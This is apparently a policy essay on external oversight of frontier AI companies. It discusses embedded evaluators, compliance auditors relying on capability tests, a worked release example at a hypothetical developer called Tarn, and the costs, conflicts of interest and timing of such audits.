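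Dario Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside AI companies is now one of five elements in the legislation he outlines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. One speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. Amodei proposes this to control the pace of development, but it would also give outsiders more time for testing than the 20 business days that the GPAI Code treats as enough for most tests.

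Anthropic has started bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for a law. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was getting employee-like access and would publish its results. The consulting company Accenture is also to evaluate models. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

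An embedded evaluator would do both jobs: it tests models during training, but can also follow a company's decisions, talk to its staff and, in Anthropic's words, "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, and that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the incident supports its argument, because the model that did most of the damage was never meant for release.

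The plan's main weakness is that developers still set the terms. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September, promising assessors employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the agreements do not give them that access. A compliance auditor could have checked whether OpenAI kept the pledge if Altman had defined the access.

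Embedding also creates a conflict of interest that a visiting evaluator can avoid. Someone who sits with Tarn's safety team for a year will be asked for advice, and it would be odd to refuse. If Tarn then builds a filter based on that advice, the evaluator should not judge it. An outside auditor who visits less often could check the filter and whether Tarn gave the embedded team what it asked for.

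### How an auditor can rely on an evaluator

Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who uses an expert must check the expert's competence and ties to the client, understand the field well enough to judge the work, agree on its scope, and decide whether the result is adequate for her purpose. Her report must not suggest that using an expert reduces her responsibility. Brundage and colleagues would apply a similar rule from AAL-2 upwards, where a lead auditor brings in specialists and takes responsibility for the whole audit.

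For Tarn's biology test, she might check these points:

- Competence: the evaluator has run comparable tests before, and his biologists have worked on the relevant stage of laboratory work.
- Independence: he owns no shares in Tarn, is not negotiating for a job there, and could survive without its fees and computing credits.
- Method: he chose tasks that biologists consider real obstacles, fixed faults in the setup before the final run, and kept every answer. She has a biologist of her own rescore 30 of them.

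Often Tarn itself will have hired the evaluator. The auditor can still use his report as evidence after similar checks, but she should ask who chose the tasks and whether Tarn asked for changes to the draft.

A compliance auditor can rely on a capability evaluator for a fact, such as a score of 64 on a named test. She should not adopt his view that the model is safe, because she has no criteria for judging that view. If she can't assess his method either, she should attach his report under his name and state that her audit opinion does not cover it.

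### One release, from test to decision

Suppose Tarn plans to release a new model in six weeks. In its framework, Tarn promises an outside biology test with at least 20 business days of access. If the model scores 60 or more on the best of three attempts, the safety committee must approve extra safeguards before release.

Tarn first freezes the model and records its fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the model's files and changes if anyone alters them. In the first two weeks, the evaluator tests a version that does not refuse requests, and its best score is 64. Tarn's engineers therefore switch on a stronger filter. The evaluator spends the next two weeks attacking the model with the filter on and gets no harmful answer in 3,000 attempts. He signs a report that lists the scores, the fingerprint, the settings and the methods he had no time to try.

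The auditor has been reading Tarn's records since the second week. In the fifth, she checks the evaluator's work as described above and confirms that he had his 20 days. Switching off refusals changes the model's files, so the version he tested for ability has a different fingerprint from the one on sale. She therefore also checks the training records that link the two. She checks that the filter covers every route to the model and reads the minutes in which the committee approved it. Then she signs an opinion that Tarn took the steps its framework requires.

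In the sixth week, Tarn's chief executive reads both reports and has to decide whether to release the model.

| Document | Who signs | What the signature means |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | Evaluator | "I ran these tests on this version and got these results" |
| Compliance opinion | Auditor | "Tarn did what it promised before this release, in all material respects" |
| Release decision | Tarn's chief executive | "I consider the remaining risk acceptable, for these reasons" |
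| Order to delay or stop | Regulator, if the law allows it | "The release may not go ahead until Tarn meets these conditions" |

The chief executive has to judge whether the model is safe, and could support that judgement with a reviewed safety case. Neither outsider signs a statement that the model is safe. All three documents would go to the board committee and the regulator before the launch, so that someone other than Tarn's managers could object.

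If an engineer retrains the model the day before launch to fix a fault, its fingerprint changes and neither report covers the new version. The evaluator would have to rerun at least some of the tests, and the auditor would have to confirm that nothing else had changed. Tarn will dislike the extra work, but without it the company could publish two reports about a version it never released.

### Cost and duplicated access

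Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an engagement costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. Major models come out roughly every 110 days, or 3.3 times a year, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite. One AAL-2 engagement a year and an AAL-1 test for each release would therefore cost about $2 million to $3 million. This is around 0.5% of revenue for a company just above the Illinois threshold of $500 million. The think tank interface calls the cost of outside assessment minimal for the few companies that spend millions or billions on training. A start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend more than a tenth of it on the same assessments, so a law should exempt small companies unless their models are among the most capable.

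Who pays the assessor matters more than how much they pay. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as small organisations that can easily become dependent on the companies they assess. A firm that coordinates both audits and evaluations for a developer has more income to lose. Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to handle accreditation, funding and independence. Developers could pay their fees to such a body, which would then choose the assessor.

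The auditor rarely needs the model and the evaluator rarely needs the board minutes, so Tarn can avoid giving both teams full access, which would double the number of outsiders who could leak its secrets. The evaluator can work on a secured system at Tarn, and the auditor can read the evaluator's file there instead of getting a copy of the model. Some duplication is still useful. For example, the auditor and evaluator can get their lists of Tarn's models from different sources so that they don't both miss the same model.

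### Blurred responsibility and false confidence

When something goes wrong, each outsider may blame the other. The evaluator could argue that he only reported a score, and the auditor could argue that she relied on an expert. Separate signatures reduce this problem, as long as each report states what its author checked personally. Liability may also narrow the auditor's questions. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, from a US government agency, cites a comment that if auditors can be liable for false assurance, audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. Narrow questions are an advantage in this arrangement because the harder ones go to the evaluator and to Tarn.

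False confidence is more worrying. A customer who sees two clean reports may think that Tarn has passed two independent checks, when one mistake could have produced both. Suppose the evaluator's setup is poor and the model scores 41 instead of 64. Tarn's framework then requires no extra safeguards, and the auditor correctly confirms that Tarn was free to release the model without them. Her opinion makes the flawed test seem more reliable than it is.

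She can limit the damage by testing how much her conclusion depends on the score. Her report might state that Tarn complied if the score is right, that the evaluator used only one setup, and that a score 19 points higher would have required safeguards. Desai also wants reports to state what assessors left out, because customers may mistake a narrow result for a general endorsement. More access does not solve this on its own, because an embedded team can run a bad test as easily as a visiting one. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the point about access in its title.

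### Yearly audits and releases every few months

A yearly audit is slow compared with how often the companies it covers release models. If Tarn breaks a promise at a random point in the year, the auditor arrives about six months later on average. If she then needs two months to report, her report comes eight months after the breach. At one major release every 110 days, Tarn will have launched about two more models by then.

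Testing each model before release is faster but can delay the launch. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework in which a US government body, CAISI, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed its deadline. The rule's strength would therefore depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish its evaluations on time. The institute also suggests that a government team could be quicker and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover. That is plausible for tests, which need a few very good teams, but less so for audits, since accounting firms already have thousands of people who can check records.

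Brundage and colleagues propose matching each check to how fast its subject changes. An auditor would examine governance and security once or twice a year, and a release or serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would monitor settings that can change in an afternoon, such as which customers' requests go through a filter. According to Desai, the American accountants' institute and the company AIUC already offer something similar for AI agents, a joint service that pairs SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a company's controls, with technical tests repeated every quarter.

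Continuous checks suit simple facts, such as whether a filter is on. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off on its contractors' platforms for about 11 months, and a yearly audit might have taken place before the gap opened or just before it closed. An automatic count covering those platforms could have raised an alarm within a day. But software cannot judge whether a committee took a warning seriously, and an alarm is useless if the person on duty misjudges it, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

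If the auditor runs the monitor and Tarn comes to depend on it, she becomes part of the controls she is supposed to assess. Tarn should run the monitor and give her a live copy of the results that its staff cannot edit. Her opinion could then lapse under set conditions. For example, if the share of answers passing through the filter dropped below 99.9% for more than an hour, her opinion on the filter would lapse until she found out why.
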